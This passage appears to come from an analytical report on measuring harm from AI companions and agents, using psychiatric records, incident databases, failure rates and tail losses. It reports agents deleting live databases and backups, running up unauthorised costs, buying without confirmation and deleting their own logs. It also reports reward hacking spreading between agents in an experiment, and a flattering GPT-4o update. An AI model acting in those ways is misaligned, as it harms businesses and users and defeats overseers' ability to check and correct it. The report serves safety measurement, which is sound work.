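Night use is more closely tied to a specific harm than total hours are, since an hour of conversation at 3 a.m. usually replaces sleep. A company can calculate night use from its logs if it knows the user's time zone. The company would have to look for changes in each person's pattern, because a nurse who works night shifts may chat at 3 a.m. without losing sleep. None of the companion studies used night-time activity to define heavy use, so there is no evidence yet that it predicts harm better than total hours.

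Lost time with other people has the best support. Time with others changed in the expected direction when Zhao and colleagues took AI away, and its loss accounted for part of the association in the 2026 Character.AI study. The important measure is how much each person's social time has changed, because someone who sees friends for an hour a week may always have done so or may have dropped from ten hours. A company can't see this change in its logs, so it would have to ask users. Asking every few months about the past week would avoid relying on their memory of how social they used to be.

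Spending as a share of income worked well as a measure for gambling, where bank records showed that a small group spent very large amounts. None of the companion studies described here measured what people paid, and no companion company appears to have published how its revenue is distributed across users, which total revenue alone would not show.

The usefulness of a spending measure would also depend on how an app charges. With a flat subscription of $10 a month, someone who talks to a companion all night pays the same as someone who opens it once a week, so spending wouldn't identify heavy users. If an app sells extra messages or virtual gifts, a few users could spend far more than the rest, as in gambling. Bank records might not reveal them, because a payment through an app store can appear on a statement under the store's name. Companies could publish the share of revenue from their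 top 1% of payers, and the median and 99th percentile of what people pay.

For most companion apps, hours of use and night use would be the best measures for finding people who may be at risk, because a company can log both for every user. The company could then survey a random sample of all users, plus extra people from the top 1%, about how much time they spend with others and how they feel when they can't use the app. After weighting the answers to correct for the extra people, it could estimate what share of the users who have withdrawn from friends and family are in that top 1%.

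## What can clinical records and incident reports add?

Researchers can also start with people who are already in hospital, or whose families have reported that something went wrong. This approach suits severe but rare harms. A survey of 5,000 people might include nobody whose psychosis a chatbot had made worse, but a psychiatric hospital treats people with psychosis every day. Its records also show what happened to them, whereas OpenAI's estimate of possible psychosis or mania is based only on what users write. However, these cases alone do not show how common a harm is.

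### Two searches of psychiatric records

A Danish team led by the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard searched the records of nearly 54,000 patients of the Central Denmark Region's psychiatric services. *AI and mental health* (Petrova, 2026) describes the method. The researchers searched more than ten million notes, which staff had written between September 2022 and June 2025, for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty misspellings. They found matches in 181 notes about 126 patients. Two researchers read these notes independently and discussed the ones they disagreed on.

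They judged that chatbot use had potentially harmful consequences for 38 patients. Eleven had worsening delusions, six had suicidal thoughts or asked about self-harm, and five used chatbots in ways that reinforced an eating disorder, such as counting calories. The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, for example to understand their symptoms.

The 38 patients are 0.07% of everyone in the records and 30% of those whose notes mention a chatbot. Neither figure is a rate of harm. The first is probably too low because staff did not routinely ask about chatbots, and the second covers only patients whose chatbot use staff thought worth recording.

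*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar search at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Of 215,712 people who had received mental health care between December 2022 and April 2026, 73 had a diagnosis of psychosis and a relevant mention of AI in their notes. The researchers rated 28 as "AI psychosis", meaning that chatbot use had made the psychosis worse. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use, and 17 had used AI in neutral ways, such as looking up recipes.

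Bergson and colleagues divide the 28 cases by all 215,712 patients to get 0.013%, and suggest that this agrees with OpenAI's weekly figure of 0.07%. The two figures are not comparable, because the first is a share of patients over more than three years and the second is a share of users in a single week. The Vanderbilt denominator also includes people treated for any mental health problem, though only those with psychosis could become cases. If 5% of the patients had psychosis, the rate among them would be 0.26%.

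The more useful result is that 17 of the 28 patients (60.7%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 17.6% of the neutral group and 28.5% of those with delusions about AI. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News that people in the early stages are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them (*AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode*, 2026). Part of the difference may come from the records, since clinicians probably take a fuller history from a new patient than from one they have treated for years.

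A first episode of psychosis does not mean that the chatbot started it. Using four categories devised by the Harvard psychiatrist John Torous and colleagues, the raters judged that the chatbot had amplified existing or emerging symptoms in 18 cases and had set off psychosis in a previously healthy person in only three. In Harvard Gazette's *What to make of 'AI psychosis'?* (2026), Torous also describes such cases as very rare.

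### What clinicians write down

A keyword search finds a case only if someone wrote one of the search terms in the notes. The Danish search would miss a note about a patient who talks to Replika all night unless it contained the word "chatbot". Broader search terms find more cases but also more irrelevant notes, which the Vanderbilt raters had to discard by hand.

Raters then have to judge, often from a few lines, whether the chatbot made the patient worse. The Vanderbilt raters agreed 86.1% of the time, compared with about 35% expected by chance. They could still agree on a wrong answer, because a note may contain only the clinician's guess about cause. Researchers at UCSF and Stanford are studying patients' chat logs to find out whether heavy chatbot use or psychosis comes first, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*.

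Trends in clinical notes are even harder to interpret, because clinicians are becoming more aware of chatbots. Suppose chatbots worsen the condition of 1,000 patients in a region every year. If clinicians record the chatbot's role for 2% of them one year and 6% the next, the count rises from 20 to 60 although the harm has not changed. The Danish researchers found a clear increase over time, and Østergaard attributes part of it to greater awareness among staff, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. He also thinks the 38 cases are only "the tip of the iceberg". Greater awareness can inflate the trend even while the recorded total remains far too low.

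The Vanderbilt trend has the same problem. Of the 28 cases, 24 came after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model later criticised for flattering its users. An even spread over the study period would have put about 16 cases after that date. But ChatGPT also gained hundreds of millions of users in those years, and the press began to write about AI psychosis. The team started its search because clinicians at the hospital had noticed more such patients, so Vanderbilt may also have had more cases than a typical hospital.

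One check is to compare mentions of chatbots that involve harm with those that don't. If staff are only writing about chatbots more often, both should rise at a similar pace. This check fails if clinicians have learned to look specifically for harm. A better solution is the routine questioning that *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) recommends, in which clinicians ask patients with new psychosis or mania about chatbots as routinely as they ask about drugs, and record the answers in a standard form. The number of known cases would jump at first. But if clinicians also recorded how many patients they had asked, researchers could divide by that number and follow a meaningful rate from then on.

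### What 185 reports of harm show

People who never reach a psychiatric hospital can report harm themselves. The Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots, collected accounts through a form on its website between August 2025 and February 2026. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) received 237 de-identified responses for *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*. They excluded duplicates and responses with too little detail, which left 95 accounts by the affected people and 90 by relatives, partners, friends and others. Two raters with clinical experience coded each account, and a third settled disagreements.

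The accounts contain the information about severity that a prevalence rate leaves out:

| Reported outcome | Accounts (of 185) |
|---|---|
| Social isolation | 105 |
| Breakdown of a relationship | 61 |
| Admission to hospital | 39 |
| Loss of a job | 31 |
| Loss of a home | 17 |
| Death by suicide | 4 |

The raters found delusions in 102 accounts, and the chatbot had endorsed the delusions in about half of them. Concrete outcomes were easier to code than symptoms. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the raters' agreement was 0.74 for hospital admission, 0.52 for delusions and 0.35 for whether the person had developed a new mental illness.

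The results also depend on who filled in the form. Isolation appears in 84% of the accounts by other people but in 31% of those by the affected people. Someone with delusions may not recognise how much they have withdrawn, or families may report mainly the worst cases. The form for relatives and friends also had no question about earlier psychiatric diagnoses, so these appear in 55% of first-hand accounts but 9% of the others, and the combined figure of 32% is probably much too low.

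None of these percentages measures the risk to chatbot users. About a fifth of the accounts mention hospital, but that share is probably higher than among all harmed users, because people are more likely to seek out a support group after a hospital stay than after less serious harm. Nobody knows how many people saw the form or how many were harmed and did not report it. ChatGPT features in 126 accounts and has about 900 million weekly users, but the ratio of one account for every 7 million users mostly reflects how few people have heard of the Human Line Project.

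The accounts also cannot show what raises the risk. In 42 of them, the person used a chatbot for most of their waking hours, or repeatedly for at least eight hours at a stretch or overnight. To find out whether such use is dangerous, researchers would need to know how many people use chatbots this much without coming to harm. Morrin and colleagues call their findings preliminary signals and do not claim to estimate prevalence or establish cause.

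### How many incidents were there?

Incident databases collect cases from a wider range of sources, mainly the news, but an entry may not correspond to a single case. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026) is one entry in its incident monitor and covers the whole Danish study. The entry also states that chatbot use "directly led" to worse mental health, although the Danish researchers stress that they did not establish cause.

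Mengesha and colleagues searched two databases for the US conversations they count as harmful, in which a chatbot responds badly to suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The size of the problem depends almost entirely on how one counts:

| What is counted | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Instances of harm those entries describe | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 |
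| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 |
| Individual instances in the OECD monitor, without duplicates or general reports | 1 | 4 |
| Estimated number of such conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million |

The jump to at least 10,014 instances comes mostly from two entries, one about OpenAI's announcement on users with suicidal thoughts and the other about an assessment of chatbot characters that promote harm.

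Even a careful count of individual cases has the weakness of any raw count:

Recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harm that gets reported

If use doubles and harm per use halves, the total amount of harm stays the same. But if journalists also report three times as large a share of cases, recorded incidents triple.

Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to test news-based counts against better data. California requires companies testing these cars to report every collision within ten days and their mileage every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these reports with monthly entries in the AI Incident Database. The correlation was only 0.12, and at most 0.20 after allowing for delays of up to six months. The paper also used each source separately to assign every month to a phase, such as "rapid expansion".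 The two sources agreed on 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance.

The mileage figures matter because the number of incidents in the database stayed roughly flat while the cars drove more. Incidents per million miles therefore appeared to fall, though the decline was not statistically significant. For chatbots, no public source gives the equivalent of miles driven.

### Estimating harm and exposure separately

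Mengesha and colleagues propose a way to work without such a source. After defining the question, an analyst estimates total harm and total exposure in two periods. Direct measurements are best, followed by combinations of partial sources and then expert judgment. If the experts' plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst should give no estimate.

Their test on chatbots and self-harm combines partial sources. They first estimated that the number of weekly US chatbot users grew from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. They assumed that 0.15% of these users had a relevant conversation each week, based on OpenAI's rate for ChatGPT. This gave an exposure of about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

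To estimate harm, they multiplied these conversations by the share with a bad response. They used OpenAI's test results to set this share at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. Estimated harm therefore rose from 2.4 million conversations to 4 million, while harm per conversation fell from 0.60 to 0.33.

The two trends then determine one of four labels:

| | Exposure falls | Exposure rises |
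|---|---|---|
| Harm per use rises | Concentrating | Escalating |
| Harm per use falls | Receding | Mitigating |

Mengesha and colleagues classified chatbots and self-harm as "mitigating". They then ran a simulation that assumed their harm estimates could be wrong by a factor of two and their exposure estimates by a factor of 1.5. It gave a 58.6% chance of "mitigating", a 9.8% chance of "escalating" and a 31.6% chance that the case could not be classified.

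The test shows why exposure matters, since harm grew by two-thirds even as the estimated risk per conversation fell by almost half. But it provides little independent evidence that chatbots became safer. The harm estimate is exposure multiplied by the share of bad responses, so dividing it by exposure just returns that share. The share comes from OpenAI's own tests, which used deliberately difficult conversations, and is applied to every other company's chatbot. The estimate is also based on a constant 0.15% of users being in crisis, so it can't reflect any change in that rate.

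Yearly totals can also hide short episodes. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and withdrew it about a week later. Comparing 2024 with 2025 would not reveal a spike that short. The framework also counts each conversation once, whether the user ignored the reply or died. "Concentrating" means only that harm per use rises as exposure falls, so it does not show whether the harm is limited to a few people.

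### Lessons from vaccine and drug side effects

Medicine regulators have long worked with incomplete reports. In the United States, anyone can report a health problem after a vaccination to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS). *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agencies that run VAERS compare the frequency of each reported problem with a baseline. They had reason to investigate further when reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, were unusually frequent after COVID-19 vaccination.

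Suppose 10 million people receive a vaccine, and one person in 100,000 normally develops a certain illness each month. About 100 of the vaccinated people would develop it within a month by coincidence. If VAERS receives 300 confirmed reports, something is probably wrong, especially since many cases are never reported. If it receives 30, the vaccine may be harmless, or most cases may have gone unreported.

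The same calculation shows why reports about chatbots are hard to interpret. If 25 in 100,000 people have a first psychotic episode each year, about 225,000 of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users would have one even if ChatGPT had no effect. Some would have been talking to it at the time, and their families might reasonably suspect it was the cause. Researchers can check whether illness clusters in the weeks after a vaccination because its date is known, but many people use a chatbot every day, which leaves no clear periods before and after use to compare.

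Drug regulators often do not know how many people take a drug, so they compare how often reports about different drugs mention a given side effect. The same can be done for chatbots. Suppose 60 of 100 reports about one chatbot mention delusions, compared with 100 of 400 reports about all others. The shares are 60% and 25%, and their ratio of 2.4 would justify a closer look at the first chatbot. Calculating this ratio doesn't require data on use, but it doesn't measure risk. News coverage of delusions linked to one product can raise that product's ratio by prompting more people to report them.

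Dai and colleagues know of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI. Finding faults now depends largely on complaints that spread online. Complaints about the GPT-4o update spread because its flattery affected almost everyone and made for funny screenshots. Complaints about a fault that harms a small group in private would probably not spread. A permanent reporting system could reveal such faults, and the company or regulator could then use chat logs or a controlled study to test whether the chatbot was responsible.

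### Why national totals can miss serious harm

National health statistics avoid one weakness of case reports, because hospitals count patients with psychosis whether or not anyone mentions a chatbot. But the statistics are too coarse to reveal many serious harms. Suppose a country records 100,000 hospital cases of psychosis a year, and this total typically varies by 3,000 because of changes in the economy, drug use or record-keeping. If chatbots caused 2,000 additional cases a year, a standard test would have about a 10% chance of detecting the increase in a single year. Reaching an 80% chance by comparing averages would require about 35 years of data from before chatbots and 35 years from after.

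A larger country would not solve the problem. Chance alone moves a count of 100,000 by only about 316, so most of the variation comes from real changes that affect the whole country.

Torous expected a wave of patients after reading about AI psychosis, but "the wave never came". The absence of a wave is good evidence against an enormous increase in psychosis but weak evidence against a moderate one. A clinic that treats 500 people with psychosis a year would see only ten more if the national total rose by 2%, and chance alone typically moves its count by about 22 patients.

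Narrower comparisons can detect much more. The table uses the same 2,000 extra cases and assumes they resemble the Vanderbilt patients, of whom about half were under 28 and about 60% were in a first episode. The usual numbers of cases in each group are invented.

| Comparison | Usual cases per year | Typical variation | Extra cases | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 100,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 | 10% |
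| People under 28 | 20,000 | 600 | 1,000 | 38% |
| First episodes | 15,000 | 450 | 1,200 | 76% |
| Regions with early access compared with the rest | 50,000 in each half | at least 316 | 1,000 | at most 88% |

Looking at young people helps only if they suffer a disproportionate share of the harm. If the extra cases fell evenly across ages, only 400 would be under 28, and the chance of detecting them would be no better than for the whole country. First episodes are a better choice if the Vanderbilt pattern holds elsewhere, because they exclude the returning patients who make up most of the total. But neither comparison can rule out another cause that affects the same groups, such as stronger cannabis.

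Comparing regions that got access at different times controls for many such causes. If half the country receives a new chatbot feature a year before the rest, a recession or a change in record-keeping should affect both halves, so the difference between them would vary mainly by chance. Real regions never follow exactly the same trends, so 88% is an upper limit. Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026), in *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*, recommend using changes in regulation or in a platform's safety filters as natural experiments of this kind.

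Parikh and colleagues also propose recruiting teenagers who have never been diagnosed with depression, recording their chatbot use for a year and counting how many develop depression. Unlike a company's data, this would include teenagers who don't use chatbots. Teenagers already at risk of depression might be more likely to use a chatbot, so the researchers would have to measure mental health, friendships and social media use at the start. The chatbot may also change during the year, so it is important to record which version each teenager was using.

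## Which measures suit AI agents?

An AI agent can do harm directly because it has tools for running code, spending money or sending messages, while a chatbot does harm through what people read and then believe or do. In April 2026, a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the live database and all the backups of PocketOS, a company that provides software to rental businesses. The outage lasted 30 hours and also harmed PocketOS's customers, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

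A rate of harm per user would leave out those customers because they weren't the ones using the agent. It would count the episode as one user with a problem, the same as if the agent had misnamed a file. Harm metrics for agents should use other denominators, such as tasks or hours of work, and reflect how much harm each failure does and whether anyone can undo it.

### Failures per task and per hour

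Suppose an agent causes one serious failure for every 10,000 hours it works. If its average task takes six minutes, that is one failure per 100,000 tasks. If people start giving it tasks that take an hour, the rate per task rises tenfold, to one per 10,000, even though the rate per hour hasn't changed.

The hourly rate can mislead too. If a new model does the same tasks in half the time and fails just as often per task, its failures per hour double. A company should therefore publish failures per task and per hour, along with the total number of tasks and hours.

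Both totals are changing quickly. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that the number of active users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. The share of individual users who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold.

Each week, more than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once, so one person can accumulate more than 24 hours of agent work in a day. 爱范儿's *你的Codex 可能只解锁了1%，大神让它一天肝71小时* (2026), a Chinese article about the study, reports over 60 hours a day for users at the 99th percentile, though it is unclear whether this covers all users or only OpenAI's staff.

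### When one failure costs more than all the others

Suppose an agent carries out 10 million tasks a year and 0.01% of them, or 1,000, fail. In the first year, every failure costs $20. In the second year, 999 failures cost $20 each and one costs $5 million.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Failure rate | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 99th percentile of loss per failure | $20 | $20 |
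| Average loss in the worst 1% of failures | $20 | $500,018 |
| Average loss per task | $0.002 | $0.50 |
| Total loss | $20,000 | $5,019,980 |

The failure rate is the same in both years, but the total loss is 251 times as high in the second year. The single large failure makes up 99.6% of that loss. If it had cost $20 million, the total would have been about a thousand times as high as in the first year.

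Expected loss is the agent's long-run average loss per task, which equals the chance of failure multiplied by the average loss per failure. Expected shortfall, a term used by insurers and banks, measures the tail as the average loss in the worst 1% of failures. It rises sharply in the second year, while the 99th percentile of loss among failures stays at $20. An analyst has to specify whether such figures cover failures or all tasks. Among all tasks, even the 99.9th percentile of loss would be zero, because 99.99% of tasks cause no loss.

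*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses the same product to score how safely agents behave in tests, multiplying the chance that an agent breaks a rule, such as a ban on destructive operations, by the average severity of the violations. The paper leaves the result out of its overall reliability score because averaging could hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

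Their severity scale has a similar weakness. It scores a low-severity violation 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a high one 1.0, so the worst violation counts only four times as much as the mildest. In the example, the $5 million failure costs 250,000 times as much as each of the others. If an analyst scored it 1.0 and the others 0.25, average severity would rise only from 0.25 to 0.25075. The scale is adequate for comparing agents in a test environment, where nobody loses money, but a company with real losses should record them in dollars.

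### Why average losses are unstable

Suppose the agent causes a $5 million failure once per 10 million tasks on average, and that these failures occur independently. In any year, the chance of no such failure is 37%, the chance of exactly one is 37%, and the chance of two or more is 26%. The company could report a loss of $20,000 one year and more than $10 million the next without any change in the agent. It would need about 25 years of data, or 250 million tasks, to estimate the expected loss with a typical error of 20%.

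The problem is worse if losses have no natural upper limit. Suppose losses ten times as large are always one-tenth as common. Each tenfold range of losses, such as $100 to $1,000 or $1,000 to $10,000, then adds the same amount to the total. The average loss keeps growing as the sample grows, because a larger sample is more likely to include an enormous loss.

Insurers worry about this kind of distribution because one loss can exceed everything they have collected in premiums. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of it in AI. The paper estimates that AI incidents grew by about 100% a year from 2023 to 2025 while use grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the two years. Over a similar period, the largest losses seem to have increased. In 2022 the notable case was an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund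 policy. In 2025 a solar company sued Google, blaming false claims in Google's AI search feature for the loss of tens of millions of dollars in contracts.

Trout and colleagues acknowledge that the data behind the falling rate are noisy and combine very different kinds of incident. The evidence for larger losses is even weaker because it comes from a handful of prominent cases. The largest loss also tends to rise just because there are more incidents. If losses ten times as large are one-tenth as common, four times as many incidents will typically make the largest loss about four times as large. The lead author works for a company that insures AI agents and benefits if businesses fear rare disasters. Still, the rate can fall while the worst case grows.

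### What a clean record proves

For the most serious failures, a company may have no cases at all. The rule of three gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record. If each task has a chance p of failure, the chance that n independent tasks all succeed is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance at 5% gives:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

An agent that completes 3 million tasks without a catastrophe could still cause one per million tasks. At 10 million tasks a year, that rate would mean ten catastrophes annually, or $50 million in losses if each cost $5 million. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one per 10 million would take 30 million tasks without a catastrophe.

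Other industries set much stricter targets. According to Rabanser and colleagues, the US aviation regulator aims for one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Demonstrating that rate from the operating record alone would take 3 billion hours without a catastrophic error. In a study of about 235,000 people, Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. A group of that size would need about 12 years to reach 3 billion hours, even if every hour counted as autonomous work, and the agent would change many times in that period. Engineers in these industries also study how a system could fail before it does. The US nuclear regulator, for example, models thousands of potential failure modes.

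The rule of three also assumes that future tasks will resemble past ones and that somebody would have noticed any failure. A million tasks with no observed failures in a test environment are weak evidence of how an agent will behave once it has access to a company's bank account.

### Longer turns are exposure

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that the longest turns in Claude Code grew much longer while the median barely changed. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn was about 45 seconds, and varied only between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was also fairly stable. But the 99.9th percentile nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

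The longest turns then became somewhat shorter from mid-January. Anthropic suggests this is partly because the number of users doubled by mid-February, and newcomers may have made very long turns a smaller share of the total. People may also have returned from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work. Tracking a fixed group of users would help to separate these explanations.

Longer turns increase exposure, because the agent has more time to do damage before a person looks at its work, but they are not evidence that it does more damage. Among Anthropic's staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

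New users let Claude Code act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while people who have used it for 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A company that measured oversight only by approvals would miss the increase in interruptions.

The risk from an hour of an agent's work depends on what the agent can do. An agent editing a copy of some code may put nothing at risk in that time, but one with access to the live database could destroy a business in seconds. Anthropic therefore also examined 998,481 individual actions by agents its customers had built. About 80% came from agents with some kind of safeguard, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible.

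That small percentage can still mean that many tasks include an irreversible step. If such actions were spread at random, a task of 100 actions would have a 55% chance of including at least one. They are probably concentrated in certain kinds of task, but Anthropic could not check this because it could not link individual actions into tasks. Irreversible actions also vary greatly in severity, and some are as minor as sending an ordinary email to a customer. A more useful measure of exposure would be the number of hours that agents spend with permission to delete live data, make payments or contact outsiders.

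### Failures that spread between agents

The calculations so far treat each task as independent, but agents increasingly work in teams and read each other's output. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether cheating spreads between agents. The agents had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code always failed. They could pass it only by writing code aimed solely at passing the test, which their instructions forbade.

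Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours. In each network, Vaid set one agent to cheat in every round and 64 to be honest, leaving 191 free to do either. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters grew from 11% in the first round after the planted agent began cheating to 30% three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings, the share at that later point was 12%.

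An agent that cheats can also lead its neighbours to cheat, so the gap between 44% and 2% doesn't by itself show who influenced whom. Vaid's controlled comparisons are stronger evidence. Adding one instance of cheating, labelled as accepted, to a team's shared record raised cheating from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% in a newer OpenAI model.

These percentages do not estimate how often agents cheat in ordinary use, because Vaid designed the problem to tempt them and planted the first cheat. The networks also used only one model. On a second problem, none of the agents in the networks cheated, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did not cheat in any experiment that included it. But the results show that testing agents one at a time can badly underestimate how much a team will cheat. If each of the 191 agents had an independent 2% chance of cheating, about four would cheat, but in the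 silent networks about 57 did by the last round.

Clustering makes a clean record less informative. Suppose 3 million tasks come from teams of 256 agents that do one task each. If the agents in a team always fail together or not at all, the company has observed only about 11,700 independent trials. The rule of three then allows a failure rate of one in 3,900 instead of one in a million. For partial clustering, statisticians use an approximation:

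Effective number of tasks = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of tasks, m is the number in each cluster, and r is the correlation between tasks in the same cluster, from 0 for independent tasks to 1 for tasks that always share a result. Even with r at 0.1, the 3 million tasks provide about as much information as 113,000 independent ones, so the failure rate could still be about one in 38,000.

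Clustering also makes yearly totals vary more. If 1,000 independent failures are expected in a year, the count typically varies by about 32 through chance. If the same number are expected but come in batches of 100, for example because a faulty update affects many agents at once, the count typically varies by about 316. Trout and colleagues warn that over 80% of deployments depend on three model providers, so a single defect could cause failures at thousands of companies on the same day.

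Having a second agent check the first may not solve the problem. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the reviewed code went on to cheat. A company should therefore report the total number of failures, the number of separate outbreaks, and the size of the largest outbreak. When it calculates margins of error, it should treat each team, rather than each task, as one observation.

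### What reports of agent failures should record

As with chatbots, news reports of agent failures can't be used to estimate a rate. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without any attacker, but Cyera sells protection against such damage. The reports are more useful for working out which details matter.

A report should include the amount of money lost, because AI agents can run up runaway bills. One agent wasted $1,000 in tokens, a loss its CEO called "pretty annoying" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens*). Another ran up a $6,531 bill by renting far more computing power than it needed (Cross, 2026, *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network*). An agent meant to correct a company's accounts got stuck in a loop and spent about $50,000 (Churchill, 2026, *One null value,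 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*). In July 2026, a Codex agent started 826 unauthorised tasks from one request, at an estimated cost of $78,000 (Cross, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs*). The largest of these bills was Amazon's $1.8 million for a failed coding project (Udinmwen, 2026, *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain*).

Amazon's bill makes up 93% of the total for these five cases. The cases aren't a representative sample, but they show that a count of incidents can be a poor measure of the money involved. A report should also give the loss before and after any refund. In the second case, the cloud provider cut the bill from $6,531 to $1,894.

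When an agent overspends, the loss is roughly its rate of spending multiplied by the time to detection, which is the time from the first harmful action until somebody notices. The accounting agent spent its $50,000 in less than an hour. Amazon's agents spent only about $500 an hour on average, but nobody noticed for nearly five months. A spending alert would probably have prevented most of Amazon's loss, whereas the accounting agent needed an automatic spending limit.

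Faster detection does little to prevent a deletion that takes nine seconds. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes another alleged case in which a person would have had almost no time to react. The agent's permissions matter more in such cases. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, PocketOS's hosting service let a single command erase the live data and the backups without confirmation, and the agent had access far beyond the test system it was working on. Permissions matter just as much for purchases. Rabanser and colleagues cite a 2025 case in which OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, bought something without the user's required confirmation.

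An incident report should record whether anyone reversed the damage, and may need updating when they do. The OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) describes how the founder of DataTalks.Club, an online course provider, lost the data when an agent deleted live systems and backups. But TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* reports that the cloud provider restored the data within 24 hours. The outcome seems to have been worse for a Swedish reality show. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, reports that an agent deleted the final cut of the whole season, and Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* puts the loss at months of work.

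A count of people affected should include those who never used the agent, and separate people whose data were involved from people who suffered a loss. In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit wiped a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). Those figures don't show how many of the executives or companies were worse off. For PocketOS, a useful report would give how many rental businesses lost bookings or income, and for how long.

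Investigators need more than these outcomes to explain why a failure happened. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, recommend that companies keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) adds the state of the agent's memory and its connections to other agents, which would help trace a failure that spread between agents. Companies should store these records where the agent can't alter them, because the Codex agent that ran up the $78,000 bill also deleted most of its own logs.

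## Which measure should be chosen for which harm?

An organisation should start from the harm when it chooses its measures. If it starts from the data it already has, it will probably count hours or messages, whether or not those show who is being hurt.

### From a harm to a set of measures

Suppose a companion app has 100,000 teenage users, and its staff worry that some are losing sleep. The staff should first name the harm and who bears it. Here the harm is lost sleep on school nights, and the users themselves bear it. In other cases, such as when an agent deletes a database, the people harmed may never have used the agent.

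The next step is to choose the unit to count. People lose sleep by the night, so the company should count users and nights. Counting messages would make a fast typist look worse off than someone who lies awake reading long replies.

The company then needs to know whether harm rises in proportion to use or faster. Suppose 99 teenagers use the app for one hour a night and one uses it for ten. If harm is proportional to hours, the heaviest user suffers 10/109 of the total, or 9%. If harm rises with the square of the hours, that user suffers 100/199, or about half. Average use is a fair guide to total harm in the first case, but in the second the company has to measure use among its heaviest users.

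Researchers disagree about the shape of this curve even for gambling. *Gambling consumption and harm* (Kesaite, Wardle and Rossow, 2023) reviewed seven studies. Five found that risk stays low and then climbs steeply, but some of their measures of gambling used answer categories instead of exact amounts. Plotting categories such as $1–10, $11–100 and $101–1,000 at equal distances can make a straight line look like a steep curve. The other two studies avoided this problem and found that risk rises evenly, or rises early and then levels off. One of them used a method that reduces the influence of extreme values, which may have hidden some harm among the heaviest gamblers. There is even less evidence on AI companions, so a company should publish results for several bands of use instead of assuming a shape.

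Once the unit is settled, the company can pick one count, one depth measure and one distribution measure. For example, it could count teenagers who use the app for more than two hours a week between midnight and 5 a.m. on school nights. Suppose 2,000 teenagers (2%) do so in both March and September, but their average rises from three hours a week to six. The count is flat, but the depth measure, total weekly hours above the two-hour threshold, rises from 2,000 to 8,000. If the distribution measure, the share of those excess hours that comes from under-16s, also rises from 30% to 60%, their excess grows from 600 hours to 4,800.

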